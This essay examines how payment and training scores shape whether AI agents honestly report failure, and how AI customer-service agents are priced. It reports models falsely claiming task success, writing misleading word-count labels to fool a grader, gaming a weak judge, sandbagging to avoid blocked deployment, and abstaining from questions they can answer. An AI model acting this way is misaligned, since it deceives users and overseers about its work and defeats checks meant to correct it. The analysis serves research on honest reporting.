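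A false claim of success earns the firm selling the agent's work the same amount whether the agent lied or made an error, so the firm has a financial interest in the report either way. But the smallest penalty that satisfies the honesty condition for audits is not enough to make the firm correct errors. With a bonus of 20, no failure pay, a deposit of 20 and audits of half the success claims, a false claim and an admission both earn the firm nothing on average, so it has no reason to spend money checking its agent's reports.

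If the deposit is 40, each false claim costs the firm 10 on average. If an agent fails 20% of the time and always claims success, its false claims cost the firm 2 per job, so the firm would pay up to 2 per job for a check that prevented them. For the kind of errors OverclaimBench measures, comparing the report with the log might well cost less.

Paying the AI system is less promising. Payment could discourage a lie told for some advantage, provided the system values the payment more than that advantage. If carelessness caused the error, payment could also make the system check its work more carefully. It will not correct a misunderstanding about what "completed" means, which calls for clearer instructions. If the cause is a habit from training, the developer would have to change how it scores the model during training. The experiments with instructions changed some models' conduct a great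 deal without offering them anything. None of these tests offered an agent money for an honest report.

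## Experiments that change the reward for admitting failure

Researchers can change what a model gains from an honest report by promising it payment in the prompt or by changing how they score it in training. The promise depends on the model already caring about being paid, while the change in scoring does not.

### Telling a model what it will earn

Phelps and Ranson had language models play principal-agent games as early as 2023. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a recent game with exact payoffs. Two agents must each choose an option for their own case, and one option in each case is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, but it must pay a fee and give up an easy reward of its own to do so.

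In one version, the researcher scripted the partner's moves and varied the fee and the model's share of the team's reward. The easy reward was worth 0.35, so with a fee of 0.10, a model that cared only about its own score would help if its share was at least 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the break-even point and always helped when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched near that point. Fable 5 answered every question about the payoffs correctly but still helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own score.

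Some models can therefore follow explicit contract terms closely. But they were playing for points, so the result does not show that they want to be paid. The game also did not involve models reporting their own failures.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested vaguer promises on ordinary office work. Two models attempted 60 tasks that a program could check, such as finding a time when several people could meet. In half of the 240 runs, the prompt told the agent that its bonus and its job depended on showing success. Working alone, the cheaper model completed 54 of the 60 tasks with a neutral prompt and 52 with the bonus prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

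Su compared claimed success with actual success and found almost no false claims. But most of the tasks were easy, and the agents failed only 14 times, which is too few to show how a bonus affects honesty after failure. The prompt also offered no reward for admitting failure.

Su also proposes measuring how strongly an agent responds to a contract by its incentive elasticity, which is the percentage change in value delivered per unit of cost divided by the percentage change in one term of the contract. If a 25% larger bonus raises value per unit of cost by 5%, the elasticity is 0.2. To measure it, the principal randomly assigns tasks to the old or new terms and keeps everything else the same.

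Elasticity does not detect dishonesty, because a larger bonus could leave the value delivered unchanged while doubling the number of false claims. Su therefore adds a second measure, the claimed success rate minus the verified one. This would miss some false reports of failure, because they offset false claims of success. If an agent makes five of each in 100 tasks, the difference is zero. A principal should count the two errors separately.

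Su varied the bonus size only in a simulation. The simulated agent's tendency to overclaim depended on how closely the principal checked it, not on its pay, so the simulation cannot show whether a bonus makes an agent less honest.

### Failure pay as a training score

Pay for admitting failure must preserve both honesty and effort, and the same limits apply when the payment is a training score. Suppose a claim of success scores 1 unless the grader finds it false, and the grader catches 60% of false claims. A model that has failed can then score 0.4 on average by lying, so an admission must score at least 0.4 to match that. If the developer also deducts a point for each false claim the grader catches, lying scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, and admitting failure is the better choice even if it scores zero.

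Effort sets the upper limit. Suppose a real attempt at a hard task succeeds 10% of the time and costs 0.08, perhaps because the developer deducts points for long answers. A model that does not try never succeeds. If an admission scores *f*, trying is worthwhile when

0.1 + 0.9*f* − 0.08 ≥ *f*, which means *f* ≤ 0.2.

Without a penalty, the score for admitting failure would have to be at least 0.4 to encourage honesty and at most 0.2 to encourage effort, so no score works. With a penalty of 1, any score from 0 to 0.2 works. The smallest penalty that works is one third, with a score of exactly 0.2 for admitting failure. The developer could also leave out the penalty and raise the score for success to about 1.33 or more.

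The upper limit depends on how hard the task is. If a real attempt succeeds half the time, an admission of failure can score up to 0.84. Scoring it at 0.5 would therefore keep the model working on that task but make it abandon the harder one.

Mistakes by the grader can also remove the model's incentive to attempt the hard task. Suppose an admission scores zero and the penalty is 1, but the grader wrongly punishes one true success in ten. The model then gains nothing on average by attempting the task.

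### When the score ignores the report

Some training rewards only the solution and ignores what the model says about it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught small models to admit failure, then trained them further with a score that depended only on solving the puzzle. A program checked every answer, so a failed attempt earned the same score whether the model admitted the failure or claimed success.

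This score just satisfies the honesty condition, because the agent gains nothing by lying. But it is unsafe here to follow the convention of assuming that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. Feng and colleagues repeated the same training run 20 times on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The share of failures that the model admitted ended between 26% and 90%, while the share of puzzles it solved stayed between 34% and 49%. Compared with the starting model, the trained model was more candid in ten runs and less candid in the other ten.

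Tiny differences changed the outcome. In one test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly altered the rounding, and the share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%.

Other behaviours that did not affect the score drifted too. When the model had learned to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to say it, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of answers after further training. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should say it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A developer that wants honest reports should therefore train the model on when to admit failure and make honesty score clearly better than lying.

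Scoring only the outcome can also discourage admissions, because the algorithm makes everything in a low-scoring attempt less likely, including an honest admission of failure at the end. In a small pilot, Feng and colleagues exempted the admission from this effect, and the share of failures that were admitted rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Smyth and colleagues suspect that some graders even rate reports that disclose partial work below those that claim completion.

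Feng and colleagues made the results more consistent by penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour on failed attempts. The penalty lowered the share of puzzles that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved, but slightly raised the share for the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Grading "I don't know"

In training, researchers have studied "I don't know" more than any other admission of failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing answers partly because the usual tests reward guessing. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

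If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing software.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to give an answer. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, which appears to be a slip, since that is the penalty at a threshold of 67%.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. If the chance is 70%, the average is −0.2, so the model should say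 that it doesn't know.

Partial credit can produce the same threshold. If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0.75 and a wrong answer scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

Kalai et al. later revised the paper for Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They call tests that state the penalty "open rubric" evaluations. They recommend adapting existing tests this way because specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers care about.

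Under this rule, the grader knows the right answer and catches every mistake. Developers can do this in training by using questions they have already answered, but a customer usually cannot. Developers hope that a model trained on checkable questions will remain honest on questions that can't be checked.

### How models learn to give up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* considers a test-taker that knows its chances of being right and picks the best response. Training, however, changes a model gradually and can overshoot. *KARL* (2026) compares two common scoring rules for factual questions. When only right answers scored points, the model soon stopped saying "I don't know" and became more accurate, but it also gave many false answers. When a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1, the model abstained much more often and its accuracy fell.

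This can be hard to reverse because many training algorithms work by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same question. If the model answers "I don't know" every time, all the attempts get the same score and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the score for "I don't know" while training two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. The table gives some of the results. (The figure for Qwen's right answers is what remains after subtracting the other two.)

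| Model | Score for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 48.7% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Granite stopped giving wrong answers only because it stopped answering. Qwen did much better. Its share of wrong answers fell from 32.5%, and about 83% of the answers it still gave were right. But if it had hardly ever abstained before, it would have correctly answered about 19 of the 41 questions it now declined, though some of those answers would have been lucky guesses. A developer that counted only wrong answers would miss this loss of correct answers.

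The same reward did not reduce false answers on open-ended questions. The original models answered "I don't know" so rarely that the algorithm had few examples to reward. A developer may therefore need to teach a model to admit failure at least sometimes before changing the score.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can learn to refuse questions it can answer. Suppose its answers are right 30% of the time, and it earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 4.5 for a wrong one. If it answers everything, it scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 4.5 = −2.85 on average, so training pushes it to answer less. If a general tendency to answer affects all questions, training also makes the model refuse questions it knows how to answer.

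Che and colleagues show that as the model answers less often, the training signal that could change its behaviour weakens. The signal is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability of answering, so it is about 25 times weaker at a probability of 1% than at 50%. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the penalty's effect on training shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average score rises from −2.85 towards zero, which looks to the developer like steady improvement.

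Some algorithms also change the penalty, because they rescale the scores in each group of attempts by how much the scores vary. If seven attempts out of eight abstain and the other gives a wrong answer, the wrong answer's rescaled score is about −2.6 whether the penalty was 1 or 4.5. A right answer in its place would get about +2.6. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but after rescaling it has the same effect as a penalty of 1, for which the threshold is 50%.

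The mathematical results apply to simplified models, and an ordinary language model does not meet all of their conditions. But in experiments by Che and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten steps of training. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model later began to recover.

### Rewards that keep the model trying

One way to discourage giving up is to make the score for admitting failure depend on how hard the question is. *TIAR* (2026) sets this score at 1 for questions the model never gets right, 0 for those it gets right half the time, and −1 for those it always gets right. Since a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, answering still has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. But the gap in expected score between answering and abstaining is twice as large as it would be if "I don't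 know" always scored 0.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a related rule for agents that search for information. It treats the chance of success as at least some small value, such as 5%, so that agents don't give up too early on hard questions. It also reduces the reward for refusing when the model refuses too often.

These corrections are useful because of a weakness in rewards that depend on difficulty. If the developer estimates difficulty from the model's own attempts, a model that stops trying makes the questions look harder and so raises its reward for giving up.

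A fixed penalty also gives the model only one confidence threshold, although a customer may want cautious answers about medicine and bold guesses in a quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to follow whatever confidence target the developer states, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. It reports little loss of general ability and competitive calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

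Che and colleagues instead stop treating "I don't know" as a choice during training. The model always answers and also reports its confidence *c*, which scores

1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A separate reward for correct answers keeps the model trying. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, reporting 30% scores 0.79 on average and reporting 90% scores only 0.43. After training, the developer picks a threshold and withholds any answer below it. In the experiments, the model answered more questions than under the penalty rule, and its accuracy and calibration also improved.

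An agent could report its confidence in finished work the same way. This would help with overclaiming, but the principal could not tell from low confidence whether the agent had made a serious attempt.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test in which a model reports separately on whether it followed its instructions. After the model answers the user, another message asks it to list the instructions that applied, judge whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. Another model scores this report, called a confession, only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns more by admitting it.

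The arrangement resembles the separate reward for proven honesty in Mookherjee and Png's theory of audits. An honest confession can score as highly after a failure as after a success, so rewarding it does not make giving up more attractive. But the reward also gives the model no reason to stop cheating, so a customer who reads only the main answer may still be misled.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in half of all cases, it left about 9% of its violations unconfessed.

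In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong. These labels could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI used tasks of this kind to test whether a model would also learn to game the confession score. The company deliberately had the same weak judge score both answers and confessions. As training continued, the model became better at fooling the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed nearly every time it had broken the instructions.

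In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick, training will favour the trick. Once the model has cheated, it can easily show how, and the judge can easily check. If the judge accepts 90% of honest admissions and only 50% of false denials, training will favour honesty, even though the judge is often wrong.

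This argument is weaker for a model that can predict which denials the judge will accept. If the model claims that nothing went wrong, the judge has no specific fault to check and must review all of the work, which may be as hard as grading the original task. In the word-counting test, even a weak judge could check a violation once the confession identified it. If the judge accepted 95% of false denials and 90% of honest admissions, the same training would teach the model to deny everything.

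OpenAI's judge works without advance information on whether the model broke a rule, so developers can use the method on ordinary training tasks. However, the experiments used little computing power, and OpenAI describes them as a proof of concept.

When the model failed to confess, it was usually because it had misunderstood an instruction or not noticed a mistake. Rewarding honesty cannot make a model report an error it has not noticed. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues therefore see confessions as a complement to monitoring a model's written reasoning, which sometimes reveals such problems.

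The results on sandbagging are the most relevant to false reports of failure. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had a reason to underperform because scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. Confession training improved results on most tests but appeared to worsen them on this one. Barak and colleagues read the confessions and found that most of the apparent misses were borderline. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so to avoid exceeding 50%. This omission is serious for a principal interpreting a reported failure, because the confession confirms that the model failed without revealing that it could have succeeded.

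## Commercial AI agents: prices, disputed outcomes and who bears the loss

A vendor of AI agents responds to money whether or not its models do, so the way a business pays the vendor can affect which model it runs and how much computation it uses. In customer service, the business buying the service is the principal and the vendor is the agent. The customers who write in for help often determine whether the vendor gets paid.

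### Four ways to charge

Salesforce charges for its Agentforce agents in several ways. In May 2025, Salesforce (2025) introduced a price of $0.10 per action, such as updating a customer's record, alongside its existing price of $2 per conversation. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* also lists flat-fee access at $125 per user a month. According to Cyntexa, a consultancy, Salesforce announced a packaged service agent in June 2026 that costs $2 per resolved case.

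Suppose an agent takes four actions per attempt and solves the problem half the time. The business spends 80 cents per solved case when paying by the action, $4 by the conversation and $2 by the resolution. Paying by the action is cheaper than paying by the resolution as long as more than one attempt in five succeeds. A business that pays by the resolution is partly buying protection against failed attempts, and also gives the vendor a reason to avoid them.

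Payment per token (a small unit of text that language models process) or per hour works much like payment per action. A failed attempt earns the vendor as much as a successful one of the same length, and a long attempt earns more than a short one. Under a subscription, the vendor saves money by using less computation, and the business can respond only by cancelling.

Paying the vendor a share of savings or revenue gives it a stake in the result, but someone has to work out how much of the result the agent caused. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists saved cancellations and additional sales among the outcomes a business can pay for. If 40 customers who asked to cancel stay after talking to the agent, the business pays for 40 saved cancellations. If 30 of them would have stayed anyway, it has paid four times the listed price for each customer the agent saved. An AI laboratory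 that took a share of the value its models created would have the same problem, and its customers would gain by understating that value.

| Payment | Who pays for a failed attempt | Who decides that it failed | Which misreport pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token, action or hour | The business | Nobody, because the bill depends on the vendor's meter | The vendor exaggerates usage or bills a cheap model as an expensive one |
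| Subscription | The business, through the fixed fee | The business, when it decides whether to renew | The vendor exaggerates success before renewal or hides a switch to a cheaper model |
| Per resolved case | The vendor, up to the cost of the attempt | The customer's reply or silence, sometimes with a check by an AI model | The vendor counts an unsolved case as solved; the business denies a resolution if its word counts |
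| Share of savings or revenue | The vendor, up to the cost of the attempt | Whoever calculates the gain | The business understates the gain; the vendor claims gains that would have happened anyway |

The second column covers only the cost of the attempt. Under every arrangement, the business bears any further damage unless the contract provides otherwise.

### When silence counts as success

Intercom charges $0.99 when its agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a guide to these charges, defines two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies that the answer helped. In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. The business therefore pays $0.99 when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. For businesses that use Fin with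 another company's helpdesk software, Intercom's *Fin pricing* sets 24 hours of customer silence as the threshold for an assumed resolution.

There is a good argument for counting a customer's silence as success, since satisfied customers often leave without saying so. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the original 2023 price as payable only when a customer confirmed that the answer had worked. That rule would leave the vendor unpaid for many good answers.

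However, counting a customer's silence as a resolution weakens the vendor's incentive to solve the problem. Suppose 95% of customers leave without asking for more help when Fin solves their problem, and 40% do so when it doesn't. Solving a problem then raises Intercom's average income by 0.55 × $0.99, or about 54 cents, instead of 99 cents.

Intercom also earns nothing when Fin says it has no answer and a member of staff takes over. If Fin gives a poor answer instead, the same 40% chance that the customer doesn't reply earns Intercom about 40 cents on average. This is the audit contract with no failure pay and no penalty, under which honesty is worthwhile only if detection is certain. Asking a clarifying question is also risky for Intercom, because it doesn't charge if the customer fails to reply. None of this shows that Intercom trains Fin to give poor answers, and doing so could lose it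 subscribers.

Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. This works like a delayed audit, but it misses a customer who phones instead or buys from a competitor.

Other rules depend on details that a business could easily overlook. Sher states that Intercom never charges if a customer asks for a human, but then describes an exception. If the business has Fin collect more information before handing the customer over, and the customer gives up at that point, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

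Intercom also charges for some conversations that a person has to finish. A handoff to staff costs $0.99 when it completes a procedure the business wrote, but is free when Fin hands over the conversation under a general escalation rule. The business can therefore change its bill by moving an instruction from one settings page to another.

In sales, Intercom charges $9.99 for each prospective buyer Fin classifies as meeting the business's criteria and $0.99 for each it classifies as not meeting them. Intercom therefore earns $9 more when Fin classifies a doubtful case as meeting the criteria. The business writes the criteria and can read the conversations, so it can at least check a sample.

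### A second opinion from the vendor's model

Zendesk, which also sells customer-service software, no longer charges for a case just because the customer stopped replying. Under terms introduced on 18 May 2026, it waits 72 hours after the last message and then uses a language model to assess from the text whether the agent solved the problem. If the assessment is positive, the case is a "verified resolution" and counts against the business's paid allowance. Otherwise it is a "contained resolution", which is free.

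This is better for the business than a rule based only on silence. Suppose 100 customers leave without a word and 40 of them still have a problem. If the model detects half of those failures and approves every real success, the business pays for 80 cases instead of 100.

But the model reads only the conversation, and AI judges in Advani's tests often could not distinguish false successes from real ones on that evidence alone. An older version of Zendesk's terms calls the checker "our LLM", so Zendesk was using its own model to decide whether it had earned its fee.

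Earlier rules required less evidence. Under pricing introduced in August 2024, Zendesk counted some automatic replies as resolutions if neither the customer nor staff replied within 72 hours. One user complained on Zendesk's support site that the company had counted an out-of-hours message flow as an automated resolution.

A reported success rate can also differ from the rate the business pays for. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* explains that its headline resolution rate now includes contained cases. If 100 conversations include 50 verified and 20 contained resolutions, the old formula gives 50% and the new one gives 70%, but the business still pays for 50. A manager who didn't know about the change would see a large improvement, although the agent has done nothing differently.

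If a business disputes a charge, the vendor usually has better records. Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, quotes an assurance that a disputed bill can be checked against session counts, resolution metrics and full transcripts. Those records can show whether the vendor applied its definition of a resolution correctly, but not whether a silent customer still had a problem. The business could find that out by contacting a random sample of silent customers.

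### Losses larger than the fee

Cancelling a $0.99 charge does not compensate a business for a lost customer, let alone a deleted database. A warranty, under which the vendor pays when its agent fails, can cover some of this loss and improve the vendor's incentives.

The honesty condition for audits gives the smallest warranty that removes the gain from lying. If an admission of failure earns nothing and customers expose 60% of false resolutions, a warranty of $0.66 on top of the cancelled fee is enough. If customers expose only 10%, the warranty has to be $8.91. The damage to the business from a false resolution may be far greater.

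A generous warranty also gives the business a reason to invent failures, so payouts should not depend on the business's word alone. A complaint from the customer is better evidence, if the customer gets no part of the payout. Such independent evidence is easier to get in customer service than in research or software, where the only person who sees the result is often the one who has to pay for it.

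An insurer can take on losses that would bankrupt a small vendor, but it usually knows even less about the agent's work than the vendor or the business does. It can leave part of each loss with the vendor so the vendor still has a reason to prevent failures. Failures that share a cause are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the failures are independent, claims average $1 million a year and exceed $2 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 businesses depend on the same model and fail together, the average is the same, but each year there is a 1% chance that claims reach $100 million.

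To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often agents fail, which public complaints cannot establish. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected nearly 700 incidents that users reported between October 2025 and March 2026. Such reports help show what can go wrong. For instance, the support agent in Mittal and colleagues' Reddit posts marked tickets as resolved too early, a false claim of completion that a price per resolution could reward.

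A collection of user posts includes a false completion claim only if the user discovers it and decides to post about it. If agents make 100,000 false claims, and users discover 10% of them and post about 1% of those, the result is 100 posts. A widely read news story could double that number without any change in the agents. Nobody knows how many tasks the people who did not post had given their agents, so the number of incidents cannot be converted into a rate. The posts also leave out most false reports of failure, because users seldom discover them.

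### Paying by an automated score

A business can deter an AI vendor from secretly running a cheaper model by tying payment to an automated score. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024), the business sends a prompt, the vendor chooses a model, and an evaluator, such as a set of software tests or another language model, scores the answer. The business commits in advance to a payment for each score and cannot charge the vendor for a bad one.

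With a pass-or-fail evaluator and two models, the smallest bonus for a pass that makes the vendor use the better model is

extra cost of the better model ÷ difference between the two pass rates.

The bonus of 20 in the running example follows the same rule, since 12/0.6 = 20. The bonus depends on the gap between the models, not on how hard the task is. Saig and colleagues found that the easier of two programming benchmarks required the larger payment, because the better model's lead over the alternatives was smaller on that benchmark.

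An unreliable evaluator makes the contract more expensive by narrowing that gap. If the evaluator in the running example gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, a working agent passes 62% of the time and an idle one 38%. The bonus then has to rise from 20 to 50, which raises average pay from 16 to 31. If the evaluator is wrong half the time, the two pass rates are equal and no bonus can give the agent a reason to work.

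The business also needs to know how often each model earns each score, but it doesn't need the vendor's exact costs. An upper limit on how much more the best model costs to run is enough. Saig and colleagues tested how much more a business pays when it knows only this limit, using three Llama 2 models whose answers GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. The cheapest contract that worked for every cost below the limit raised average pay by 15%.

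That contract pays only for the highest scores, which could deter a risk-averse vendor. A contract designed to keep the largest possible payment low pays nothing for poor answers, a basic amount for most others and a higher amount for exceptional ones. When the costs are known, it reduces the largest payment from 10.6 to 6.2 dollars per million tokens but raises the average from 4.2 to 4.7.

The benchmarks represent real work poorly, as Saig and colleagues acknowledge, and the Llama 2 models are now old. A more serious problem is that the scores must come from an evaluator the vendor cannot influence. If the vendor adapts its answers to score well with the evaluator, the pass rates measured beforehand no longer apply.

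### Choosing a model and a token budget

A vendor can also save money by letting a good model stop too early. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* studies a vendor that chooses both a model and a number of tokens, and receives a share α of the value of the resulting accuracy. Once a model has used enough tokens to begin producing answers, its accuracy after *x* more tokens is

*q* = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)),

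where *M* is the highest accuracy it can reach and *k* is how quickly it approaches that limit. If each token costs *c*, the vendor keeps adding tokens until its share of the next small improvement no longer covers the cost. It adds none unless its share exceeds τ = *c*/(*Mk*). If only one model is available, the best share for the business is √τ, provided that this also covers the tokens the model uses before it can answer anything.

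With two models, the vendor typically switches to the stronger one only when its share passes a certain threshold. For two small Llama models on a set of mathematics problems, the stronger model can reach 82% accuracy and the weaker one 50%, but the stronger one costs four times as much per token. If the business is content with the weaker model, the best share to offer is 14%, at which the vendor delivers 43% accuracy and the business keeps value equivalent to 37 percentage points. At a share of about 37%, the vendor switches, accuracy jumps to about 70% and the business keeps more, about 45 points.

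A share of 30% is worse for the business than either. The vendor still uses the weaker model, but with more tokens, and delivers 47% accuracy, of which the business keeps only 33 points. A business that raises its payment a little and sees almost no improvement may still be paying less than it takes for the vendor to switch to the stronger model.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* compares these predictions with the choices of a learning program that played the vendor and tried to maximise its profit. The table gives the results for six pairs of models on the mathematics problems.

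| Weaker and stronger model | Predicted share at which the vendor switches | Share at which the program switched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 37% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | 73% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 26% | 29% |
| Llama 1B and Gemma 4B | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 1B and DeepSeek 1.5B | None (always the weaker model) | None (always the weaker model) |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma 4B | None (always the stronger model) | None (always the stronger model) |

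The predictions are fairly accurate, but the token costs are not market prices. The researchers chose most of these costs so that the vendor would switch at some feasible share. The threshold also depends on the task. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, it rose to 59% for the Llama pair and fell to 31% for the DeepSeek pair, so a share that works for one kind of job may be too low for another.

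When three larger language models played the vendor instead, they chose the stronger model more often as the share rose, but used fewer tokens than would have maximised their profit. A vendor that lets a language model manage its costs may therefore respond to a contract less precisely than the theory predicts.

As in the earlier linear contracts, a fixed payment does not affect the vendor's choices. If the business pays a constant fee to measure the quality of each answer, the best share stays the same, and the fee only determines whether hiring the vendor is worthwhile. In the Llama example, the business should not buy if measuring an answer costs more than the roughly 45 points the business would keep.

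This assumes that the business can measure how accurate the work is, as the researchers could because their test questions had known answers. A business that cannot would have to base the share on a hidden sample of questions with known answers, since the vendor could report any figure it liked.

### Customers who can leave at any time

Most AI services let the buyer stop at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can keep a price per success from influencing which model the vendor uses. Suppose the buyer resubmits the same task until it gets a success, then leaves. The vendor eventually collects one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model that costs less in total to reach a success.

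In the running example, an agent that works needs 1.25 attempts on average, at a total cost of 15. An idle agent needs five attempts on average, which cost it nothing, and the business has to wait four times as long. A larger bonus does not help, because the agent collects it once either way.

Velasevic and colleagues found that vendors can face the same temptation with real models. On a software benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50% of the time, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much. Each success with Opus would therefore cost the vendor about 2.75 times as much as one with Sonnet.

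A contract that pays only if every attempt succeeds has the opposite weakness. A business that leaves after the first failure never pays, so the vendor has no reason to use the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues derive the contract with the smallest maximum payment among those that work no matter when the business leaves. When the relationship ends, the business pays a fixed sum if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the better model as under the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. In the running example, it pays if at least half of the attempts succeeded.

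If the business makes at most two attempts, the required sum is 40. If it always makes both, an agent that works is paid 96% of the time and spends 24, so it keeps 14.4 on average. An idle agent is paid 36% of the time and also averages 14.4, so the sum is just large enough to make working as good as idling. If the business leaves earlier, working is strictly better for the agent. In exchange for this flexibility, a business that leaves after one attempt still pays 32 on average, twice what the ordinary bonus would have cost.

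To calculate the payment, the business must know the models' success rates and the extra cost of the better model. If it doesn't know the cheaper model's success rate, it can still judge the vendor's record against a promised level of service. The business starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by a number below 1 after each success and by a number above 1 after each failure. If the score is too high when the business leaves the vendor, it refuses payment.

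For a promised success rate of 80%, the score could be multiplied by 0.8 after each success and 1.8 after each failure, with a limit of 20. Six failures at the start would raise the score to about 34, so the vendor would lose its payment if the business left then. A vendor that always has at least an 80% chance of success faces at most a 5% risk of being refused payment, however the business decides when to leave. A higher limit would protect an honest vendor better, but the business would have to offer a larger payment to preserve the vendor's incentive to use the better model.

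The contract depends on both sides accepting a pass or fail result after each attempt, and on the tasks being as hard as expected. If half the tasks were impossible, an agent that worked on them all would succeed only 40% of the time, and would usually be treated as idle under the contract. A vendor could protect itself by reserving the right to decline a task before starting, or by having an independent party choose the tasks that count towards payment.
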